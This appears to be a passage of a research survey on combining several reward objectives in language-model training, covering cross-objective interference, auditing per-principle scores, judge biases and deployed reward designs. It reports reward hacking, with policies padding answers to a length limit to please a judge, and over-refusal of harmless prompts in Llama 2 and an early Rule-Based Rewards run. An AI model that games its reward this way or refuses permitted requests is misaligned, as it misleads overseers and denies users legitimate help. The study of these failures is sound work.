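*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine of these algorithms on nine language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Five of the algorithms combine rewards: a fixed weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, a smoothed Tchebycheff rule, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, adjust how much each objective contributes to the gradient. The tasks covered competition and school mathematics, instruction-following, programming, safety and summarising.

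On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one reward was for correct answers, one for clear steps, and one for answers shorter than the average so far in training. The following results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

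In training with all three rewards, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell by 0.141 while answers became clearer and shorter. When accuracy was the only reward, it fell by only 0.059 from its peak, so most of the loss came from training on the objectives together. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. They count a run as showing it if one score falls from its peak by more than random variation and more than 15% of its range, while another improves.

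The choice of base model often affected results more than the choice of algorithm. Lu and Jiang ran the nine algorithms and their own method on three models, and interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs on MATH-500. Eighteen of those 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum showed interference, and most methods improved all three scores. Larger models showed the same split. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, while on Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another.

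Performance fell similarly on other tasks. With a fixed weighted sum, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank to about four tokens and left out nearly everything. The safety task showed no interference, but the model already scored 0.999 for harmlessness on the task's classifier before training, so the task is a poor test of conflicts between harmlessness and helpfulness.

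On MATH-500, drops in accuracy were hard to predict from the objectives' gradients, which rarely pointed in opposite directions. MGDA, which should help every objective at each step, lost 0.42 from its peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than any other method. This may be because its guarantee assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas training estimates gradients from a limited number of answers.

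The instruction-following task shows how differently the rules can behave. "Helpfulness" here is only a count of words, up to 150.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Smoothed Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |

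The Lagrangian method had a minimum of 0.85 for conciseness and missed it badly. The Tchebycheff policy gave one-token answers.

### Why a rising total can lower a score

Lu and Jiang explain interference with what they call a covariance law. Let s(y) be the combined score of an answer y, and let p(y) be its current probability. An ideal small training step makes high-scoring answers more likely:

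$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)} \;\approx\; p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

where s̄ is the average combined score. Multiplying by one principle's reward r(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in that principle's average:

$$\Delta \bar{r} \;\approx\; \eta \;\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

Performance on a principle improves if answers that do well on it tend to have high combined scores, and declines if they tend to have low ones.

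Lu and Jiang illustrate this with a model that has only two answers, one good and one bad by the standard of a particular principle. If p is the probability of the bad answer, the covariance is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}})$$

Suppose the good answer is correct but long and unclear, and the bad one is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness, the good answer gets a combined score of 1/3 and the bad one gets 2/3. If each appears half the time, the covariance for accuracy is 0.25 × 1 × (−1/3), or about −0.08. Each training step makes the wrong answer more likely, until the model gives it almost every time. Putting more than half the weight on accuracy would reverse this.

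The law fits some of the results. In the instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But on MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, even though accuracy fell sharply from its peak. Lu and Jiang reply that the law describes only a single step. However, a series of ideal steps, each with positive covariance, should raise accuracy, so the fall must come from something the law leaves out, such as large steps, sampling noise or differences between training and test problems.

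They also analyse whether training as a whole reaches its best combined score. Training can stall if the model gives the best answer little probability, or if the updates from different tokens cancel out. This might explain why base models differ so much, but calculating the quantities involved takes too much compute for current language models, so the explanation remains untested.

### Correcting the decline with COVER

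COVER, Lu and Jiang's method, tracks a running average of a covariance for each objective and raises the objective's weight whenever that average falls below a target. It never lowers a weight directly, though an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a target of 0.40 for accuracy cut the drop from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

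The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range didn't help. The targets that worked were so high that training never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With the highest target, that weight rose from 33% of the total to 74%. COVER therefore acted more like a schedule that gradually gives accuracy priority than a controller that holds the covariance at a target. The timing of the weight changes may still matter, because on the instruction-following task, the model trained with COVER followed more instructions (0.714) than one trained with the weights fixed at COVER's average weights (0.676).

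COVER also cut the loss in programming from 0.141 to 0.090, but again reduced conciseness. The summaries collapsed too quickly for COVER to prevent it. With a 7B model, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped, and a target of 0.40 made the average drop worse than with fixed weights.

### What separate scores reveal during training

The run that lost accuracy was a success if the three scores are weighted equally, because its final scores average 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on accuracy alone. A developer who saw only the average would have had no reason to intervene. With separate scores, the developer can see accuracy peak and decline, and can keep an earlier version or change the weights.

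COVER gained 0.077 in accuracy but lost 0.100 in conciseness. Clarity was already about 0.99 and could hardly rise, so the result would not be an improvement if the scores were weighted equally. It is an improvement only for someone who cares more about accuracy than brevity, as most people with a mathematics problem would. Separate scores made the problem visible, but deciding to correct it required a judgement about priorities.

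| Method | How training sets the weights | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | Shortest mix of gradients | Scales and starting model |
| PAMA | Smallest advantage | Scales, and ignoring negative advantages |
| Dynamic weighting without stated preferences | Size and agreement of gradients | Scales, starting weights and learning rate |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | Waives some penalties | Weights and temperature |
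| Constrained training | Multiplier | Limits, and weights for principles without limits |
| COVER | Raises weights when covariance is low | Starting weights and a target for each objective |

Some of these choices are much easier than others for people without technical training to discuss. They can debate whether average harmlessness should be at least 0.6 if someone explains the scale. They would have little to say about whether a temperature should be 0.01 or 0.05, although that setting determined whether the model in Tan and colleagues' experiment was funnier or more helpful.

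## Tests of whether per-principle scores can be audited

Separate scores can show a developer that accuracy is falling while the total rises. They should also help a reviewer understand individual decisions. A reward model with one head shows only which answer scored higher and by how much. A score and a weight for each principle also show which principle decided the result. Wang and colleagues gave this as a main reason for building ArmoRM, but they did not test whether reviewers could use its scores this way.

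Suppose a reward model scores two answers as follows:

| Principle | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y | Effect on X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.24 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.02 |
| Weighted total | | 0.68 | 0.64 | +0.04 |

X wins, although only safety favours it. A reviewer who prefers Y can now say where the reward model went wrong. The reviewer could argue that Y deserved 0.57 for safety instead of 0.5, or that 0.05 of the weight should move from safety to helpfulness. Either change would make Y win. The reviewer could also object to adding up the scores, since Y's lowest score is 0.5 and X's is 0.3, or point out that a relevant principle, such as privacy, has no score. Someone who saw only the two totals could not make these objections precisely.

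The objections are useful only if the score labelled "safety" measures safety, and checking that is a different task from reading it. Auditing a reward model can mean at least four things:

- Reading the scores and weights behind a decision. Anyone who has a model like ArmoRM can do this.
- Validating the scores by comparing them with people's judgements of the same quality. Many studies bear on this, and the results are mixed.
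- Tracing how the scores affected a policy trained on them. A few experiments do this.
- Holding someone answerable for the weights. None of the studies below tests this.

Most of the validation studies tested prompted judges (general language models given a written criterion) rather than reward heads trained on ratings. Results for one may not carry over to the other.

### Reading a score after the length correction

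ArmoRM's scores are harder to read than those in the example, because the model subtracts part of the verbosity score from every head before weighting it. A head's contribution to the total is therefore

$$g_i \,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big)$$

and not its weight times its raw score. In the earlier example, the correction changed the helpfulness scores of a long and a short answer from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.6. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6, helpfulness contributes 0.30 to the long answer's total and 0.36 to the short one's. The raw scores favour the long answer and the contributions favour the short one, although both carry the label "helpfulness".

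Reviewers can undo the mixture by collecting all the deductions in one term:

$$R = \sum_i g_i\, r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

In the example, raw helpfulness now puts the long answer ahead by 0.06, and the deduction for length puts it behind by 0.12. An audit in this form would show that length decided which answer scored higher. Reviewers could then ask whether the extra length was padding, a question they would not think to ask if they saw only the corrected helpfulness figure.

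### Ratings that rise and fall together

A reward head can learn a distinction only if the ratings it is trained on reflect it. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, the human ratings for two labels can differ very little. The table's correlations with helpfulness come from *HelpSteer2* (2024), and its other two columns come from *Poolwise* (2026), which analysed the same ratings.

| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement of one annotator with the others | Share of variation between prompts |
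|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings are almost the same. This may be reasonable, since a wrong answer seldom helps anyone, but it makes the weights hard to interpret. If two heads nearly always agree, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes any ranking, so a reviewer who reads that correctness has 10% of the weight learns little about how much it matters to the result.

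Nearly two thirds of the variation in complexity ratings is between prompts, so a complexity score depends more on the question than on the answer. Annotators also agreed least about complexity.

*RM-Bench* (2024) directly tested trained heads in Nvidia's 340B reward model, which has heads for correctness and verbosity, by scoring right and wrong answers in short and long versions. If the heads worked as labelled, right answers would score higher for correctness whatever their length, and long answers would score higher for verbosity whether right or wrong. The heads came close to this on simpler tasks. On mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a reviewer could not have relied on the correctness score there.

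Prompted judges can also fail to score qualities separately. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected 12,000 judgements from GPT-4o on five criteria and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same variable, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Safety was almost unrelated to it, at 0.10. The test prompts may have raised few safety issues, in which case the result is little evidence of how well the judge separates safety from style when both are at stake.

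### Halo effects in judges and people

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of particular qualities. Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model to remove the part of each sub-score predicted by the essay's quality and the judge's severity, then measured the correlation between the remainders.

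The study prompted 12 language models to score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, and compared their halo with that of trained people who had scored English essays. The models seemed somewhat worse. But when models and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median of the models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
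| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as unsettled, because these values depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. The evidence is clearer that scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper models did this, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. One likely reason is anchoring. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when a model writes several scores in one output, the later scores shift towards the earlier ones.

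Trained reward heads have no scoring order, since the model computes all their scores at once. But scoring each principle in a separate call can't make their scores more independent either. ArmoRM's 19 heads use the same backbone features, so none of them can make a distinction that the backbone misses. They are also trained on ratings that may contain the annotators' own halo effect.

Differences in severity were a larger problem than halo in Sunkavalli's study. All 12 models ranked the Brazilian essays about equally well, with correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Updating one model to its next version lowered its scores by 133 points. A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge compares two answers, but it matters when a score must meet a fixed minimum. A harmlessness floor of 0.5 could become much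 stricter or looser after the judge is updated, even if nobody changed the number.

### Changing one quality at a time

A more direct test is to edit an answer so that only one quality changes, then check which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, such as swapping sentences to damage coherence and misspelling words to damage grammar. They applied the edits to 1,000 texts and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model trained for judging, to score the results on various criteria. All three confused criteria to some extent, changing their scores for qualities that an edit should not have affected. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of another quality better than human ratings of the same quality.

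Those models are now old, but newer work has found related faults. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven prompted judges could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, and others made a claim broader or more confident. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With thresholds set so that the judges were about equally stable, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have. They detected broader claims 12 percentage points more often than more confident ones.

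These judges would pass a check that only measured whether they score the same content consistently, but so would a judge that always returned 0.7. An audit of a "calibration" or "honesty" score therefore needs both repeated scoring of the same answer and pairs of answers that differ in honesty.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the criterion instead. They kept 1,000 medical conversations and answers fixed, reversed the meaning of a criterion, and had Qwen2.5-7B judge the answers again. Its verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, since an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". To avoid this problem, a second experiment kept the criterion fixed and used pairs of answers, one written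 to satisfy it and the other to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so these results are a reason for caution about small judges, not an estimate of how the best current ones would perform.

### Comparing scores with human labels

Current judges still differ from people on individual criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three prompted judges and two classifiers with human labels on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, including ratings from HelpSteer2. On the HelpSteer2 ratings, the prompted judges matched the human rating exactly 39% to 55% of the time. A rule that gave a fixed rating regardless of the answer matched 60% of the time, and the better classifier matched 63% of the time.

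The judges agreed much more with each other than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the average agreement between the prompted judges and one classifier was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the prompted judges' agreement with the human labels was 0.31. When that classifier gave a wrong answer with high confidence on criteria with graded ratings, 96% of the prompted judges' verdicts matched it, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce. Developers who check one judge against another could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

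However, the human labels aren't a perfect standard. People may have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention, and most of the judges did score lower than people almost everywhere. HelpSteer2's labels also overlap. If annotators let helpfulness affect their ratings of correctness, a judge that kept the two apart would look less accurate.

People also mix up criteria, even when they have clear instructions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers confused one criterion with another, sometimes rewarded length and apparent effort over factual accuracy, and didn't reliably become more accurate with practice. A good validation set would therefore include some answers with known faults, such as planted errors, so the correct score doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

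Some criteria are easier to validate than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement between judges on whether an answer refused a request, which is visible in the text, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. A reviewer could reasonably trust a judge's refusal score and doubt the same judge's cultural sensitivity score.

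### What reward-lens tested

Even an accurate score doesn't reveal how the network arrived at it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, released a software library in April for looking inside reward models. It relies on the fact that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. The reward multiplies the final total by a fixed list of numbers, w, so the reward splits into one contribution per component:

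$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \big( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \big) + b$$

Here h₀ represents the input, a and m are what the two parts of layer ℓ add, and b is a constant. The formula omits a final rescaling step. Reading off these contributions is called linear attribution.

Nadaf used activation patching to test whether large contributions indicate important components. The model processes the preferred answer with one component's output replaced by its output for the rejected answer. If the reward changes a lot, the component matters causally. Nadaf ranked 64 components by contribution and by patching effect in two widely used reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has one head, and ArmoRM. The average correlation between the rankings was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so larger contributions did not predict greater causal importance in either model.

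In one helpfulness comparison, part of Skywork's last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect on the reward. Patching the corresponding part of the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for changes late in the network, while all later layers depend on the early ones.

ArmoRM was the library's stress test because its gate combines 19 heads differently for each prompt, so it has no fixed w. For overall analyses, the library averages the 19 heads equally and leaves out the gate, so it decomposes a different reward from the one ArmoRM uses to rank answers. A later test could use the exact list of numbers that the algebra for ArmoRM gave for each prompt, which includes the gate and the length correction.

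The negative result is also narrow because it rests on one comparison per model for each of three categories of test question (helpfulness, correctness and safety), which are not reward heads. The contributions it measures belong to layers, not principles. The split into +0.24, −0.18 and −0.02 for answers X and Y is exact arithmetic on the final scores, and nothing in *reward-lens* contradicts it. It is still unknown which features of an answer raise the score from ArmoRM's safety head, and whether they have anything to do with safety. The library gives access to each head separately, so researchers could patch components and watch one head at a time, but Nadaf does not report such an experiment.

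Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied qualities closer to individual principles. They trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and the models trained for both often did worse than the specialised ones. They also found neurons that causally promoted one quality while often suppressing the other. Neurons that contributed to both qualities had disproportionate influence and represented them in incompatible ways. If two heads on a shared backbone relied on such neurons, a change meant to improve one score could also change the other, although the study did not test models with several heads.

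### From scores to the trained policy

Researchers have to train a policy on a score to trace its effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4B Qwen model with the same medical criteria and five different judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. An audit of the criteria alone would have missed the cause of this spread.

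In the same study, tracking answer length separately from the judges' single overall score exposed reward hacking. With one judge, 97% of the trained policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. With another judge, 43% did, and adding a length penalty cut this to 0.2% while the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Length is easy to measure exactly, so this is better evidence for keeping separate measurements than for trusting a learned score for honesty or harm.

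A separate length score does not always prevent hacking. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains one head for quality and another for length, on prompts unlike those the reward model had learned from. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on human preferences. Quality fell when they trained a policy on ODIN's reward, but rose slightly when they used ODIN only to select the best of several answers. Averaging the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separate model that scores several attributes worked better than ODIN in both tests, but did worse in selection than an ordinary reward model alone because the second model was weak. In these experiments the extra scores changed the reward automatically, and nobody inspected them for signs of hacking.

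Another approach makes more of the criteria checkable by ordinary code. Yu, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model only to extract a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, which a program then compares with the correct value. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. In the team's audits, this reduced the number of failed answers that wrongly received credit. A trained judge still decides the vaguer criteria. It reached 95.0% accuracy per criterion on a held-out test covering both kinds, but the reference verdicts used to develop it came from other language models, so the figure may reflect their shared errors.

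None of these studies gave one group of reviewers the scores for each principle and another group only the total, then compared how many faults they found. A developer could run such a test with reward models that contain planted faults, such as a safety weight that is far too low for medical questions or a helpfulness head that rewards length. The test would also need to measure false alarms, because a breakdown may persuade reviewers that a sound decision was wrong.

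### Who answers for a weight

If a developer set the safety weight at 0.6 by hand, a reviewer can ask why it isn't 0.55, the value at which Y would have beaten X. The developer may have a good reason, or may have to change the weight. If a gate produced the 0.6, the reviewer can still read the number, but no person chose it for that prompt, and the comparisons used to train the gate don't include a reason for it.

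Someone can still be responsible for a learned weight, as a bank is responsible for the decisions of its credit-scoring software. This responsibility requires a named person or team with the authority to change the gate, a record of which data trained it, and a way for people affected by its decisions to object. A company could arrange all of this for a reward model with one head, and publishing 19 scores for every answer doesn't ensure any of it.

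## What developers have done in deployed systems

DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have all described how they scored some principles separately in training and then combined the scores. In the cases that developers have published, their own research staff are usually responsible for how the scores are weighted. These publications are good evidence that a developer used a design, but weaker evidence that the design caused the released model's behaviour, because a new release usually changes the data, the base model and the written policies as well.

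### Sparrow's 23 rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) presented Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot that could search the web, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 short rules, such as a ban on financial advice, after consulting research on harmful language and an in-house legal expert. Raters then picked the best of several answers and, in a separate task, tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and recorded whether it did.

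The team trained a preference model on the preference judgements and a rule model on the judgements about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The rule model reads a dialogue together with one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it, so it needs no separate head for each rule. For reinforcement learning, the team averaged the rule scores and added the result to the preference score. The two models' outputs had different ranges, so the team first normalised each with a running mean and standard deviation, much as GDPO later did within groups of answers.

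When Sparrow was in use, it could also write eight answers and show the one with the highest combined score. Here the team multiplied the scores:

$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{\bar R}} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

R is the answer's preference score, R̄ is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the probability that the answer follows rule i. Suppose an answer is certain to follow 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last one. The average used in training is 0.96, while the second factor in this formula is 0.82. Multiplying therefore penalises a single clear violation about four times as heavily, but does not come close to vetoing the answer.

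Training on the preference score alone made Sparrow's answers more popular but made it break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and so did including hostile conversations in the training data. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. These comparisons show that the rule judgements helped. No version merged them with the preference judgements into a single reward model, so the comparisons don't show whether the two had to stay separate.

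Sparrow did not improve on five rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice and insults. The team had collected less data for these five. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. They also thought the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should eventually be adjustable after training.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta released its Llama 2 chat models to the public, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives the full rule for combining their rewards. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each because it expected a single model to struggle with both. Each model also learned from some of the other's data, so the separation was only partial. On safety comparisons, the safety model judged 64.5% correctly and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was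 wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model judged 63.2% correctly and the safety model 56.2%.

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x came from one model or the other:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged in advance the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. It chose the threshold of 0.15 by running the safety model on a test set, where 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold received its full helpfulness score. Meta then converted the resulting score to a scale without upper or lower limits and standardised it, partly to balance it against the KL penalty.

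This rule has no weights, and on a tagged prompt it gives no direct reward for helpfulness. But it does not always put safety first. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives only 0.05, so training favours the unsafe answer.

To measure the effect of safety training, Meta trained six versions of its model, using from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples and keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples in each. As safety data increased, Meta's own reward models gave higher average safety scores and about the same average helpfulness scores, but wrongful refusals became more common. These stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.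 The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the switch between reward models, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum would have done better or worse.

### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI keeps a general reward model and adds a correction for safety. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used this method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain how it works:

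1. Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental towards the user" or "complies with the request".
2. A written policy assigns each kind of request a response type. The model should refuse briefly, refuse with empathy (for example, when someone mentions self-harm) or comply.
3. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. These probabilities, and some combinations of them, become features φᵢ. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type.
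4. The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

People choose the order in which answers should rank, and an optimiser finds weights that produce it. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with the forbidden content. The team generated four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. It then fitted the weights to minimise

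$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the helpfulness model gives forbidden instructions 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The loss for this pair reaches zero only if the rules favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. The weights therefore depend on how wrong the helpfulness model was as well as on how much a rule matters, and a new helpfulness model would call for new weights. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

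Members of the research team, who could not see which model had written each answer, rated the results for the largest models:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The middle row is an example of early merging, since those safety comparisons went into the same reward model as the helpfulness data. In a first attempt, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety data made up only about 1% of the comparisons. Too few of the comparisons for safe prompts had included a refusal as the bad answer. The team corrected the data by hand before producing the figures in the table. With Rule-Based Rewards, a wrongful refusal lowers the reward directly, so the penalty doesn't depend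 on whether a reward model learned it.

This is one of the better arguments for late merging from a developer's own work, though the two methods also differed in who judged the answers and how detailed the instructions were. A narrower experiment changed only the weights. With the fitted weights, 94.5% of a medium-sized model's answers were free of forbidden content, and the model avoided refusing 93.7% of safe requests. With a stronger set of weights that the researchers chose by hand, the figures were 98.6% and 87.7%. Preferring the fitted weights was therefore a decision to accept more forbidden content in exchange for fewer refusals of safe requests.

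Mu and colleagues used a simplified example policy, and OpenAI's announcement gives no weights for GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini, so outsiders know the form of the reward for those products but not how much each rule counted.

### GPT-5 and a product of two scores

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced training that had centred on when to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for safety-related prompts as

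$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Applied to the four answers from the earlier example, with harmlessness standing in for safety, these rules give different rankings:

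| Answer | Weighted sum, equal weights | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Llama 2, tagged prompt | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| C (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| D (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

GPT-5's rule and Llama 2's rule for untagged prompts both select B, the balanced answer that no weighted sum selects. Both rules require two scores, so keeping the scores separate does allow a different trade-off here.

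Multiplying also avoids one problem with weights, because doubling every safety score would not change the ranking. But the trade-off still depends on how harshly the grader treats minor violations. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the formula can rank an answer with a violation above a compliant one. A fully helpful answer (h = 1) with a minor violation (s = 0.7) scores 0.70, while a fully compliant answer (s = 1) with h = 0.6 scores 0.60. If the grader gave the same violation 0.5, the compliant answer would rank higher.

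To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit activity, though the team thinks these answers were mostly less severe.

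This is a much better test than comparing two released models, but it changed the example answers as well as the reward. It also compared multiplying the rewards with training on refusals, so it doesn't show whether multiplying works better than adding. The comparison between GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 showed larger gains, including on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Among the answers judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may explain only part of these gains.

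Anthropic seems to have combined the two principles earlier in the process. According to Yuan and colleagues, its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful, which balances the two without an explicit formula.

### Nvidia's return to one judge

Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2 reward model had a head for each of five qualities. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model, a language model that assesses answers in text, because such models had proved harder to exploit than Bradley–Terry ones. Nvidia trained it on synthetic safety examples, the newer HelpSteer3 collection, and votes from a public site where people compare chatbots. This is another case of early merging, since a single model learned safety and general preference together.

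Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same recipe and still handles length separately, with a reward adjustment for length and a bonus for conciseness that depends on the answer's quality. The bonus resembles the conditioned rewards that kept mathematics models from sacrificing accuracy for brevity. The team also faced a trade-off outside the reward formula. Training the model both with and without step-by-step reasoning slightly improved some benchmarks but made it noticeably worse at following instructions, so the team trained only with reasoning.

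For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained for some aims in separate stages. It first trained the model on many tasks with checkable answers, mixing them so that progress on one would not undo progress on another. It then trained on software engineering separately, because those tasks run slowly, and on human preferences last. The order and length of such stages affect the final balance between aims, although neither is a weight in a formula.

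### When a new signal shifts the balance

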